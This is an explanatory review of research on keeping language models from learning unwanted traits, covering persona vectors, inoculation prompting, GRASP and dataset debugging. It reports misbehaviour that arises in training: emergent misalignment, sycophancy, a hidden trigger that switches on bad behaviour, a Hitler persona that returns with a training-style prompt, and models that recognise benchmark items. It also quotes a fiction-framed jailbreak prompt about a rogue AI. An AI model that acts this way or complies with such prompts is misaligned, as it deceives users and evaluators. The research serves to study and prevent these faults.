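Another of their results comes closer to a fair test, because it involves removing profession from a biography, which takes far more than deleting pronouns. Classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B mostly picked up the profession, so the researchers treated profession as the unwanted cue and gender as the target. The best SAE raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. However, these are the best results over many SAEs, and again there is no word-deletion baseline.

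*SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into a standard benchmark for SAEs, and *Aligned Training* (2026) used it to evaluate a new way of training them. In the benchmark, a probe trained on labels for the unwanted cue picks the features to ablate. The score therefore measures how cleanly an SAE separates two known concepts, not whether a person can notice the wrong cue. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returned to picking the features by hand, but again used gender as the cue.

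### Tests on reward models

The critics recommended trying SHIFT on reward models, which developers use to score a language model's responses and train it to give better ones. If a reward model scores answers higher for being long or flattering, the language model learns to write such answers.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup for bold text, lists and headings. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with the markup and one without, and looked for SAE features consistently more active on the formatted version. They then ablated the top ten in each of six reward models. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average when the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points when the right answer did, because the models could no longer use formatting as a shortcut. It fell by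 1.0 point when both answers had the same formatting.

Subtracting the average difference in activations between formatted and plain text worked much worse, reducing overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, where 50% is chance. That is good evidence that SAE features are more precise than a single concept direction computed this way. But Markdown is even easier to delete than pronouns, and the main comparison doesn't include stripping it from the responses before scoring them. Most of the features were in layers 1 to 3, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Sun and colleagues also ran a small test with politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their method raised it to 66.0%.

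In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested cues that can't be removed by deleting particular words, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They trained a network similar to an SAE, with one item for each attribute. They trained the length item, for example, using differences in word count and responses rewritten to be longer or shorter.

The reward models they studied compute the score as w·h plus a constant, where h is a list of activations and w the weights of the final layer. If C is the direction in which h changes with an attribute, the edited weights are

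w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With w = (2, 1), C = (1, 1) and λ = 1, the new weights are (0.5, −0.5), and moving along C no longer changes the score. With λ = 0.5, the new weights are (1.25, 0.25), and moving along C changes the score half as much as it did with the original weights. The researchers chose λ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference data fell only slightly.

For a new dataset, the method uses the responses and their scores to choose which attributes to correct, without using data on which responses people preferred. Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks, more than with either of two methods that retrain the reward model. Language models trained with an edited reward model were also less wordy and less sycophantic, at about the same quality.

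This is the best evidence so far that developers can remove a cue that isn't tied to particular words. But Liu and colleagues had to name every attribute beforehand and supply examples of it, so their results don't help with a cue nobody has thought of.

### Finding the cue in the text

SHIFT is claimed to expose unnoticed cues, but even for this there is a simpler alternative. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) finds cues without looking inside the model.

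1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, the method checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
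4. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
5. The code then sorts the training examples into groups, and the developer retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group.

One dataset consists of sentence pairs that either agree, contradict each other or do neither. When "never" appears, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high, but a model trained on the data may or may not use that pattern. Of ten patterns, the method confirmed that one classifier relied on nine and another on six, although both had the same training data. Retraining improved accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test in which words shared by the two sentences are misleading.

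For surface patterns in text, this is probably easier than interpreting dozens of SAE features. It can't find a cue that short code doesn't capture, such as sycophancy. Steps 3 and 5 also need training examples that break the pattern, and the biographies contain none, because every woman in the training set is a nurse and every man is a professor. Ravuru and Srivastava's method might still propose "contains the word she" as a pattern, but it would have no female professors to use in checking or correcting the classifier. SHIFT doesn't need such examples, so its advantage should be greatest when a correlation is perfect and the cue is more than a set of words. None of these experiments tests that case with a judge who doesn't already know the cue.

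## Can developers change what a model learns while it is being fine-tuned?

SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. Developers can also act earlier, during fine-tuning, to try to teach the model a task without the unwanted trait that accompanies it in the data. Researchers have tried this by changing the model's activations, prompts and gradients.

### Persona vectors

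A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to extract one from the trait's name and a short description. A language model writes some instructions that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite, and the model under study answers the same questions under both. Each layer has its own vector, which is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over the answers that don't. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used a version of this method that kept a pair of answers only if a judge model rated the answer given under the trait instructions at 50 or more out of 100 for the trait and the answer given under the opposite instructions below 50.

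Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for the others. The vector for flattery is the difference, (2, 0). To track drift, a developer asks the model the same questions at intervals during fine-tuning. If the average activations move from (1, 1) to (2, 1.5), they have moved 1 unit along the vector, which is half the distance between the averages for the two kinds of answer.

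The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations caused the model to show that trait. Across fine-tuning runs, the distance a model moved along a vector correlated strongly with the change in its behaviour.

Tracking works only if the vector keeps its meaning while the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it will. In the open model Apertus-8B, vectors from early in pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) could still steer the finished chat model.

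Developers can also use the vectors to screen data. They compare each training response with the model's own answer to the same prompt and measure how much further the training response lies along the vector. Anthropic tested this on a million real conversations. Training on the samples with the highest values produced more of the trait than training on random samples, and training on those with the lowest values usually produced less. The method also found samples that a judge model had not flagged. For example, requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. But developers have to name the trait before they can do any of this.

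### Steering towards the trait to avoid learning it

In preventative steering, the developer adds a persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, which makes the corresponding trait stronger, and stops adding it when training ends. Developers can instead subtract the vector after training. Anthropic reports that this reduces the trait but also makes the model less capable.

A small example shows why this can work. Let h be the model's activation along the trait direction. It starts at 0, and the training texts fit best when it is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore raises h to 3, and the model acquires the trait. Now the developer adds a constant s during training:

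loss = ½(h + s − 3)²

With s = 3, the loss is already zero at h = 0, so training does not change h. When the developer removes s, the model shows the same amount of the trait as it did before training. With s = 4, the sum is too high, so training lowers h to −1 and the finished model shows less of the trait than the original. In both cases, other parts of the model can still learn the task. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine.

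In the original experiments, preventative steering limited all three traits on datasets that would otherwise have produced them, with little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a follow-up, researchers tested whether steering also interfered with what the model was supposed to learn. They taught a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased 20 ways. Because the model has no prior reason to believe either a new fact or an invented one, they expected this training to increase hallucination, and it did.

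| Method | Accuracy on the new facts (%) | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6 | original level |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93 | raised |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37 | original level |
| Preventative steering | 79 | original level |

Preventative steering was clearly the better of the two remedies, but the model still learned about 14 percentage points less than it would have with ordinary fine-tuning.

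Developers may also apply the method to data that didn't need it. When the researchers fine-tuned on correct medical answers with steering, MMLU scores hardly changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The example with s = 4 predicts this overshoot. It is harmless for sycophancy but could matter for a trait that is useful in moderation, such as caution.

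### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to the text of the training examples, so it doesn't require access to activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

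Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task in each. The instruction can describe the unwanted trait fairly vaguely. In one test, the training data contained a hidden trigger that switched on bad behaviour, and an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying it still worked. Instructions unrelated to the trait had little effect.

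In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a perfect spurious correlation. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2, while the test data reversed the pattern. In the training prompts, the researchers instructed the model to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance. The best version of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, even though every training example fit the pattern. Instructions that named another concept, such as food, did much worse.

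Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by testing, before training, how strongly it brings out the trait. In four of five cases, this strength correlated with how well the instruction worked (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). But small changes in wording can matter. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens as training continues.

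A more serious problem is that the trait may still appear when a prompt resembles the training prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. When asked its name in the same answer format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of answers without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% when it was restored. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

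Training on the model's own outputs reduces this effect. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers when the exact instruction was restored if it had generated the training data itself, and 21.6% if another model had. The educational version of the insecure code has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved after training on it, but gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the questions had a similar classroom framing.

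*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a version of inoculation that uses a learned token. The misalignment score rose from 0.21 under the default prompt to between 0.38 and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy, a second round of training that teaches the model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as it gives without it. Until such a remedy proves reliable, developers who use inoculation should test the model with prompts similar to the training prompts as well as with ordinary questions.

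### How the two methods differ

Both methods supply the trait during training and withdraw it afterwards, so they could work by the same mechanism. Grant and colleagues compared them on data in which a model gives malicious advice. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote the data in capital letters and chose settings for each method at which the model still learned about half of the capitalisation (51% with steering and 55% with inoculation, against 99% with no defence).

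| Measure | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after fine-tuning (0 to 100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Change in the score of an already evil model, relative to no defence | – | −61.0 | −0.7 |
| Push along the evil direction at the start of training | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the training texts before training | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |

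The push is the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations, so a positive value means that training strengthens the trait. Inoculation brings the push close to zero and lowers the loss, which fits the explanation that the instruction makes the texts less surprising. Steering reverses the push and, at this strength, raises the loss. The same happens in the earlier example when s is large. With s = 7, the loss is 8 instead of the original 4.5, and training drives h down towards −4. This difference in push probably explains why steering also reduced a trait the model already had, while inoculation hardly did.

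Grant and colleagues then tested whether the direction of the push matters. Over one epoch (a single pass through the data), ordinary training on the malicious advice gave an evil score of 90.0. Forcing the push to point away from the trait reduced the score to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait produced a score of 97.7 even with harmless training data, though that model became much less coherent.

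Neither method is better in every case. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, inoculation reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering reduced it only to 55.8. Steering also did little to prevent hallucination in the main model, lowering the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. The comparison understates how well inoculation works at full strength, because the researchers drew each instruction at random from a set of three, and a single fixed instruction protects better. At their strongest settings, both methods also kept the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit that a developer might have wanted.

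### GRASP

Steering and inoculation both need a description of the trait. In May 2026, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues published GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), which looks for the trait in the weights instead.

GRASP uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction, ΔW, to each weight matrix. A weight matrix is a table of weights that turns one list of activations into another. GRASP has three steps.

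1. Fine-tune a trial copy of the model in the ordinary way and keep the corrections ΔW.
2. Break each ΔW down into a sum of simple parts of the form σuvᵀ. Such a part measures how far the input lies along the direction v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that amount to the output along the direction u. The part with the largest σ gives the top singular vectors, u and v.
3. Discard the trial copy and fine-tune the original model again. Before each update, replace the gradient g of each matrix with

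g′ = g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ

The number uᵀgv measures how much of the gradient lies along the top part, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, with the rows separated by a semicolon. Suppose the trial run produces

ΔW = [4, 2; 2, 4] = 6 · [½, ½; ½, ½] + 2 · [½, −½; −½, ½]

The top part has σ = 6, and both u and v are (0.71, 0.71), so uvᵀ = [½, ½; ½, ½]. During the second run, one of the gradients is g = [3, 1; 2, 0]. Then uᵀgv = (3 + 1 + 2 + 0)/2 = 3, and

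g′ = [3, 1; 2, 0] − 3 · [½, ½; ½, ½] = [1.5, −0.5; 0.5, −1.5]

All four weights can still change, but not in the combination that dominated the trial run. The original model's component along that combination stays the same.

### What GRASP assumes

Nothing in these steps identifies the top part as the unwanted trait. For that, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues need three assumptions.

The trait has to be coherent, meaning that every training example pushes the weights in the same direction for the trait and only the strength varies. If a trait is made up of several separate habits, one pair of vectors captures only part of it. For this case, the researchers give a version that removes several parts at once.

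The task has to be complex. Insecure code includes many kinds of vulnerability, and each kind should push the weights in its own direction, so no single direction should account for much of the task. A narrow task could push the weights in only one direction, which could then rank first.

Finally, the original model has to assign a low probability to the trait appearing in the task. If it gives malice in a coding exercise a low probability, training has to change the model a lot for it to reproduce that malice, so the trait's share of the gradient should be much larger than the task's.

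Under these assumptions, the researchers prove that

overlap ≥ 1 − 2m/(α√r) − noise

where an overlap of 1 means that GRASP has found the trait's directions exactly. Here α is the average strength of the trait's push, m is the size of the task's average push, r is the number of directions over which the task is spread, and the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If m is half of α and r is 25, the overlap is at least 0.8, ignoring noise. If r is 1, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

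In the example, GRASP blocks the trait if the trait contributes the part with σ = 6 and the task contributes the part with σ = 2. If the sizes were reversed, it would instead block the task and let the model learn the trait.

The theorem gives no guarantee when its assumptions fail, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues count as an advantage. But the algorithm subtracts the top part even then, so a developer has to check whether the assumptions hold. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest looking for a gap between the largest σ and the next. The largest averaged 2.3 times the second in one of their experiments and 2.8 times in another. This shows that one direction dominates, but not that it represents the trait. They also advise inspecting the vectors and judging whether they are worth removing, which again requires recognising an unknown fault.

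Some evidence weighs against the third assumption. In Nadaf's model, the first training step on insecure code pushed towards misaligned answers only about 7% more than a step on the same code presented as educational, and a step on harmless chat pushed slightly more than either. This result covers only the first step in one model, but the malicious persona doesn't seem to dominate the gradient there.

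### Three experiments

The first experiment fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights on insecure code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP with concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method that removes chosen concept directions from the activations throughout training. They also tried their own gradient projection with a labelled direction, computed from responses that a judge had marked as aligned or misaligned. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. The task score is the share of vulnerable code on held-out coding prompts, which was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

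| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, SAE features | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

After three epochs, GRASP had removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task score. With the labelled direction, misalignment came back in the second epoch, which the researchers attribute to the model learning new directions for the persona.

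In the second experiment, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned from conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about twenty to about four of the 800 answers per model. The fine-tuned model followed the style of the medical data as closely as it did without GRASP (2.28 out of 5). Removing the same direction from the activations during training left more misaligned answers than GRASP (1.3%) but matched the style better (2.85). Removing it only when the model answered questions left 0.3% misaligned answers, but the model refused 65 of the 800 prompts and its style score fell to 1.18.

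The third experiment used posts about personal finance from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated topics, such as immigration, from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP it rose to 0.397, less than half the increase. The quality of the financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 for the original model. GRASP therefore limited the damage from a poor dataset but did not help the model learn anything useful from it.

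All three experiments used LoRA. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code brought out the malicious persona in a 32-billion-weight model under LoRA, but not when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. GRASP's results may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning, where the trait could take a different form or be absent.

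### Learning arithmetic without the pirate speech

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to see what a single training example would teach a model. The essay uses a text with simple arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and makes it talk like a pirate.

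To separate the two effects, Goodfire splits the gradient with an SAE. For each feature i, it computes

contribution of feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ · (vᵢ · g)

where fᵢ and vᵢ are again the feature's activity and direction, and g is the gradient with respect to the activations. If a pirate feature has an activation of 3 at some token and the gradient along its direction is 0.4, that token contributes 1.2. Because the features have labels, a developer can read the result as a list of what the text would strengthen. Besides arithmetic and pirate speech, the list for this text included encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could notice an unwanted item on such a list without having thought of it beforehand, which persona vectors and inoculation don't allow.

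Developers would then choose from the list. But Goodfire warns that simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient eventually fails, because the model finds another way to express the concept. GRASP also projects a direction out of the gradient, but its misalignment figure stayed at zero for three epochs.

The essay gives no measurements for this claim, but other experiments support it. When Grant and colleagues removed the component along the evil vector from the gradient at every layer, the evil score after one epoch was 89.6 instead of 90.0. Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from the weight gradient, and misalignment went from 26.7% to 26.6%. Removing the same directions from the activations throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

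The choice of direction may explain why the other attempts failed. They took the direction from the original model or from contrasting prompts. GRASP takes a pair of directions for each weight matrix from a trial run, so it blocks changes that training actually made. Misalignment returned when the labelled direction was used, which fits this explanation. However, GRASP doesn't block other changes that could have a similar effect. In the two-by-two example, the change [½, −½; ½, −½] produces output along the same u in response to a different input direction, and the projection leaves it unchanged.

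The data may matter more. Every pirate text contains pirate speech, so the loss can't become small until the model produces it, and training keeps pushing the model to find another way to do so. By contrast, a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious on other topics, and once it has, little error remains to push the malicious persona back in. Similarly, when a developer holds the marker's weight at zero in the two-cue X-ray model, the model can remove the error using the lungs alone. GRASP's results fit this pattern, since it removed the trait completely for insecure code but only partly for the medical and political data, where the texts display more of the trait. However, the models also differed in size, so this is weak evidence.

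If this explanation is right, a developer who wants a model to learn the arithmetic but not the pirate speech should supply the pirate speech during training, by steering or in the prompt, instead of blocking it. Goodfire recommends avoiding methods that work against gradient descent and names preventative steering as one of its inspirations.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later paper from the same company, add a distinction that helps here. A model can express a concept, as when it talks like a pirate, or rely on it, as when a hospital's marker changes a diagnosis. To reduce reliance, they add a penalty to the loss:

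loss = task loss + λ · (influence of the concept on the output)²

The concept can stay in the activations as long as it doesn't affect the answer. It can also survive training against it by moving to a new direction or taking a form that a linear probe can't read. A low score along the original direction is therefore poor evidence that the concept is gone.

Researchers could test both positions by running GRASP on the pirate texts and on insecure code for many more epochs, measuring the trait in the model's answers and fitting new probes at intervals. If pirate speech returned and the malicious persona did not, the difference would come from the data. If neither returned, GRASP's choice of directions would be the better explanation. If both returned, three epochs were too few to show the failure that Goodfire predicts.

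## Can developers see what a dataset will teach before they train on it?

Steering, inoculation prompting and GRASP all change a training run, and they need either a description of the unwanted trait or a model that has already learned it in a trial run. A developer would rather find the problem in the data before training. Goodfire had listed what one pirate text would teach a model, and in June 2026 it presented a method for whole datasets, which it calls predictive data debugging.

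In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) run preference data through the model before preference training and use an SAE to look for concepts that are regularly more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. DPO will probably teach the model to express those concepts more. The researchers tested the method mainly on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models.

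### Starting from the concepts

The SAE has about 65,000 features and accounts for 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci. The paper's main text and appendix describe the SAE's layer and training data differently, which matters to anyone repeating the work. A single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the first version of the method uses groups of features.

1. Group the features that tend to be active in the same texts. This gave 814 groups.
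2. Group the pairs by topic. For each pair, add up how often each feature group is active in the two responses together, ignoring which response was preferred. Pairs with similar totals form a cluster. There were 512 clusters, with a median size of 401 pairs.
3. Score each pair on each feature group. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the group.
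4. Subtract the average score in the rest of the dataset from the average score in the cluster. The difference is the effect.
5. Compute the effect separately on the even and odd rows of the dataset. Keep it if both halves agree on the direction, and rank it by the smaller of the two values.

Suppose a group has ten features related to refusing. In one pair, six of them are active only in the rejected response, one only in the preferred response, and three in both. The pair's score is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If the average is −0.30 in a cluster of 400 pairs about crime fiction and 0.02 elsewhere, the effect is −0.32, so these pairs would teach the model to refuse less. Bhalla and colleagues also divide each effect by its standard error:

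z = effect / √(s²ᵢₙ/nᵢₙ + s²ₒᵤₜ/nₒᵤₜ)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of pairs, each measured inside and outside the cluster. With a standard deviation of 0.4 in both and about 246,000 pairs outside, z is −16, a difference far too large to be chance.

Step 2 ignores the preference labels to avoid a circular test. If the clusters were based on the difference between preferred and rejected responses, every cluster would show such a difference. The comparison in step 4 is needed because preferred responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make most features more likely to be active in them.

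The statistic treats the pairs as independent, although many share a template or a source. The check in step 5 is meant to remove effects that don't replicate, but pairs from one template will usually fall into both halves. There are also more than 400,000 combinations of cluster and feature group, and about half of those with no real effect would agree in direction by chance. Ranking by the smaller effect is therefore a more useful safeguard than checking that the directions agree.

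### Starting from the prompts

A concept such as refusal can be desirable in one context and a fault in another. If preferred responses contain more refusals, the model may learn to refuse dangerous requests or ordinary requests for advice. The second version of the method separates these cases by starting from the prompt.

The method groups the SAE features twice, once by which are active in the same prompts, such as requests for medical advice, and once by whose activity changes together between the rejected and the preferred response. For each prompt group, it selects the prompts where the group is most active and tests whether the change from rejected to preferred response differs from that in the rest of the dataset. Each result is a hypothesis of the form "when the prompt is about X, the data favour responses with more of Y".

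In both versions, a language model (GPT-5-mini) describes each group, and a viewer lists the strongest combinations with example prompts. The descriptions only help people navigate the results and are not used in the statistics.

### Does training bear out the predictions?

Bhalla and colleagues tested these predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci. They sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after preference training, measured how active each feature group was, and compared the change in activity with the predicted change. The feature-first version reached an R² of 0.9, meaning its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The prompt-first version reached 0.58. Its prompt groups often cover only about 0.1% of the data (about 260 pairs), which may be too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

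An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it averages over many concepts and gives large changes the most weight. The feature-first version mainly picks up formatting, stock refusals and the tone of an assistant, so the figure is weaker evidence about rare faults, for which 0.58 is more relevant. The same SAE also produces both the prediction and the measurement, so a behaviour it has no feature for is missing from both and doesn't lower R².

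A developer could instead ask a language model to read the dataset and predict its effects. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for general readers, objects that such a model would have to guess what training will do, whereas activations can be measured. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives this objection some support. It reports that language models give sensible, relevant reasons when asked to explain a choice between two responses, while ordinary preference training treats every difference between the responses as a possible reason. A language model might therefore predict the lessons a person would draw from the data but miss odd ones that training would also teach. The best way to settle this would be to have both methods predict the effects of the same training run.

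Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing and debugging models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month. Ai2 (2026) described the work on Dolci favourably in a September post and quoted two of the researchers, but did not report replicating it. Other groups could try, because Ai2 has published the data, the intermediate models and the training recipes.

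### What the researchers found in Dolci

The most serious discovery was a set of pairs in which the preferred response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Many of the prompts use fiction as an excuse. In one, the model is told to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. One model refused to describe an illegal handgun modification for a supposed thriller before it was trained on Dolci, but tried to comply afterward.

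Benchmarks confirmed the change in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the largest of which was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests, so preference training had made them less inclined to refuse in general. A developer would want to keep the drop in refusals of harmless requests.

The prompt-first version found narrower faults:

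- When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more links after training, and almost all of them were invented.
- It flattered people who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Before training, it had answered them neutrally.
- It became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, which makes its scores on those benchmarks less trustworthy.
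- It wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and nearby fish die from the smell. In the training pairs, the preferred response describes the scene in detail and the rejected one politely declines.

A developer would probably have tested for harmful compliance anyway. But general tests for flattery showed almost no change, because the increase was confined to one kind of question, and nobody would have written a test for the fish. These cases are good evidence that the method can reveal faults nobody had described, although someone still has to browse the clusters and decide which lessons are unwanted.

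### Explaining a concept away

Once a developer has found an unwanted lesson, the next task is to keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues start from a known result about preference training, which seeks a high reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal outcome is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward for a response and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The reward is a single number, but the researchers treat it as a sum of contributions from many concepts, such as accuracy, formatting and flattery. A developer can then subtract the contribution of one concept:

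r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. An SAE feature, a probe or a concept direction can supply s.

Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 3, and a plain answer has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the new rewards are 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so the plain answer wins. If β is 1 and the original model finds both answers equally likely, the trained model chooses the flattering one 73% of the time without the correction and 44% with it. The preference reverses at λ = 0.4. With λ = 1, the share falls to 18%, well below the original model's 50%. But if the flattering answer were also much more accurate, with a reward of 8, it would still win at λ = 0.5, by 6.5 to 3.75.

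Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining a concept away. If flattery already accounts for the preference, the model has less to learn from that preference. They argue that four kinds of correction explain concepts away at different points in training.

- Data filtering removes the examples, or only the words, in which the concept explains the preference.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompt.
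- Steering adds the concept direction to the activations during training.
- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score from the reward, as in the example.

DPO has no separate reward model, so the correction has to go into the loss. For steering and prompting, the researchers give the form

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λΔA)

where σ is the logistic function. Δ measures how much more the model favours the preferred response, relative to the rejected one, than it did before training. ΔA measures how much more the steering or the prompt raises the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one.

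The size of the update from each pair is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λΔA). At the start of training Δ is zero, so without a correction it is 0.5. If the preferred response is the flattering one and λΔA is 2, it falls to 0.12, and the model learns about a quarter as much from the pair. If the rejected response is the flattering one and λΔA is −2, it rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the preferred response isn't the more flattering one.

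All of this assumes the concepts are statistically independent. If the flattery score also rises when an answer is merely polite, subtracting it penalises politeness too.

### Planted goblins

The researchers first tested the corrections on faults they had planted, one of which alludes to a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. The change was gradual, with no failing test or sudden jump in a training metric to point to the cause, as there usually is with a bug.

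Bhalla and colleagues planted the habit by rewriting about 5% of the data, or 87,000 responses in the first stage of fine-tuning and 13,680 preference pairs. They had to change both stages because it is hard to amplify a behavior through preference training when the model almost never shows it. After training, goblins appeared in about half of the model's answers to a standard set of test questions. In separate runs, the researchers planted excessive cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a refusal to take sides.

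They then repeated the preference training with each correction. All four substantially reduced the planted traits, though by different amounts. In one example of inoculation, the training prompt included an instruction to use the word "goblin" three to six times as a metaphor for problems. Removing individual words worked less well for traits such as overconfidence, which are spread over a whole answer.

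The paper's experiment tests the correction more than the search, because the researchers already knew each trait and computed its concept direction from pairs of answers written with and without the trait. Goodfire's summary says the method also identified the goblin data, but gives no details, such as how high the goblins ranked among the candidates.

### Faults that were harder to correct

Formatting gave a stricter test. Preference training on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes, all of which a simple text search can count. The researchers corrected for one at a time and checked what happened to the others. Reward shaping and removing individual words reduced formatting most reliably, with little loss of accuracy on the test questions. But correcting for one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too.

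Linear probes were especially imprecise, because a probe for bold text had largely learned to detect formatting in general. SAE features were more selective but had a weaker overall effect. An SAE may split bold text into several features, such as one for Markdown and another for the typesetting language LaTeX, and correcting only some of them leaves part of the habit in place. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that corrections should account for how broad concepts include narrower ones, as style includes Markdown, which includes tables.

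Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the accuracy that preference training had added. A larger λ produced more refusals, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to trade for them. Filtering can only stop the model from learning what is in the removed examples. Inoculation prompting produced no consistent improvement, and the researchers left it out of the results.

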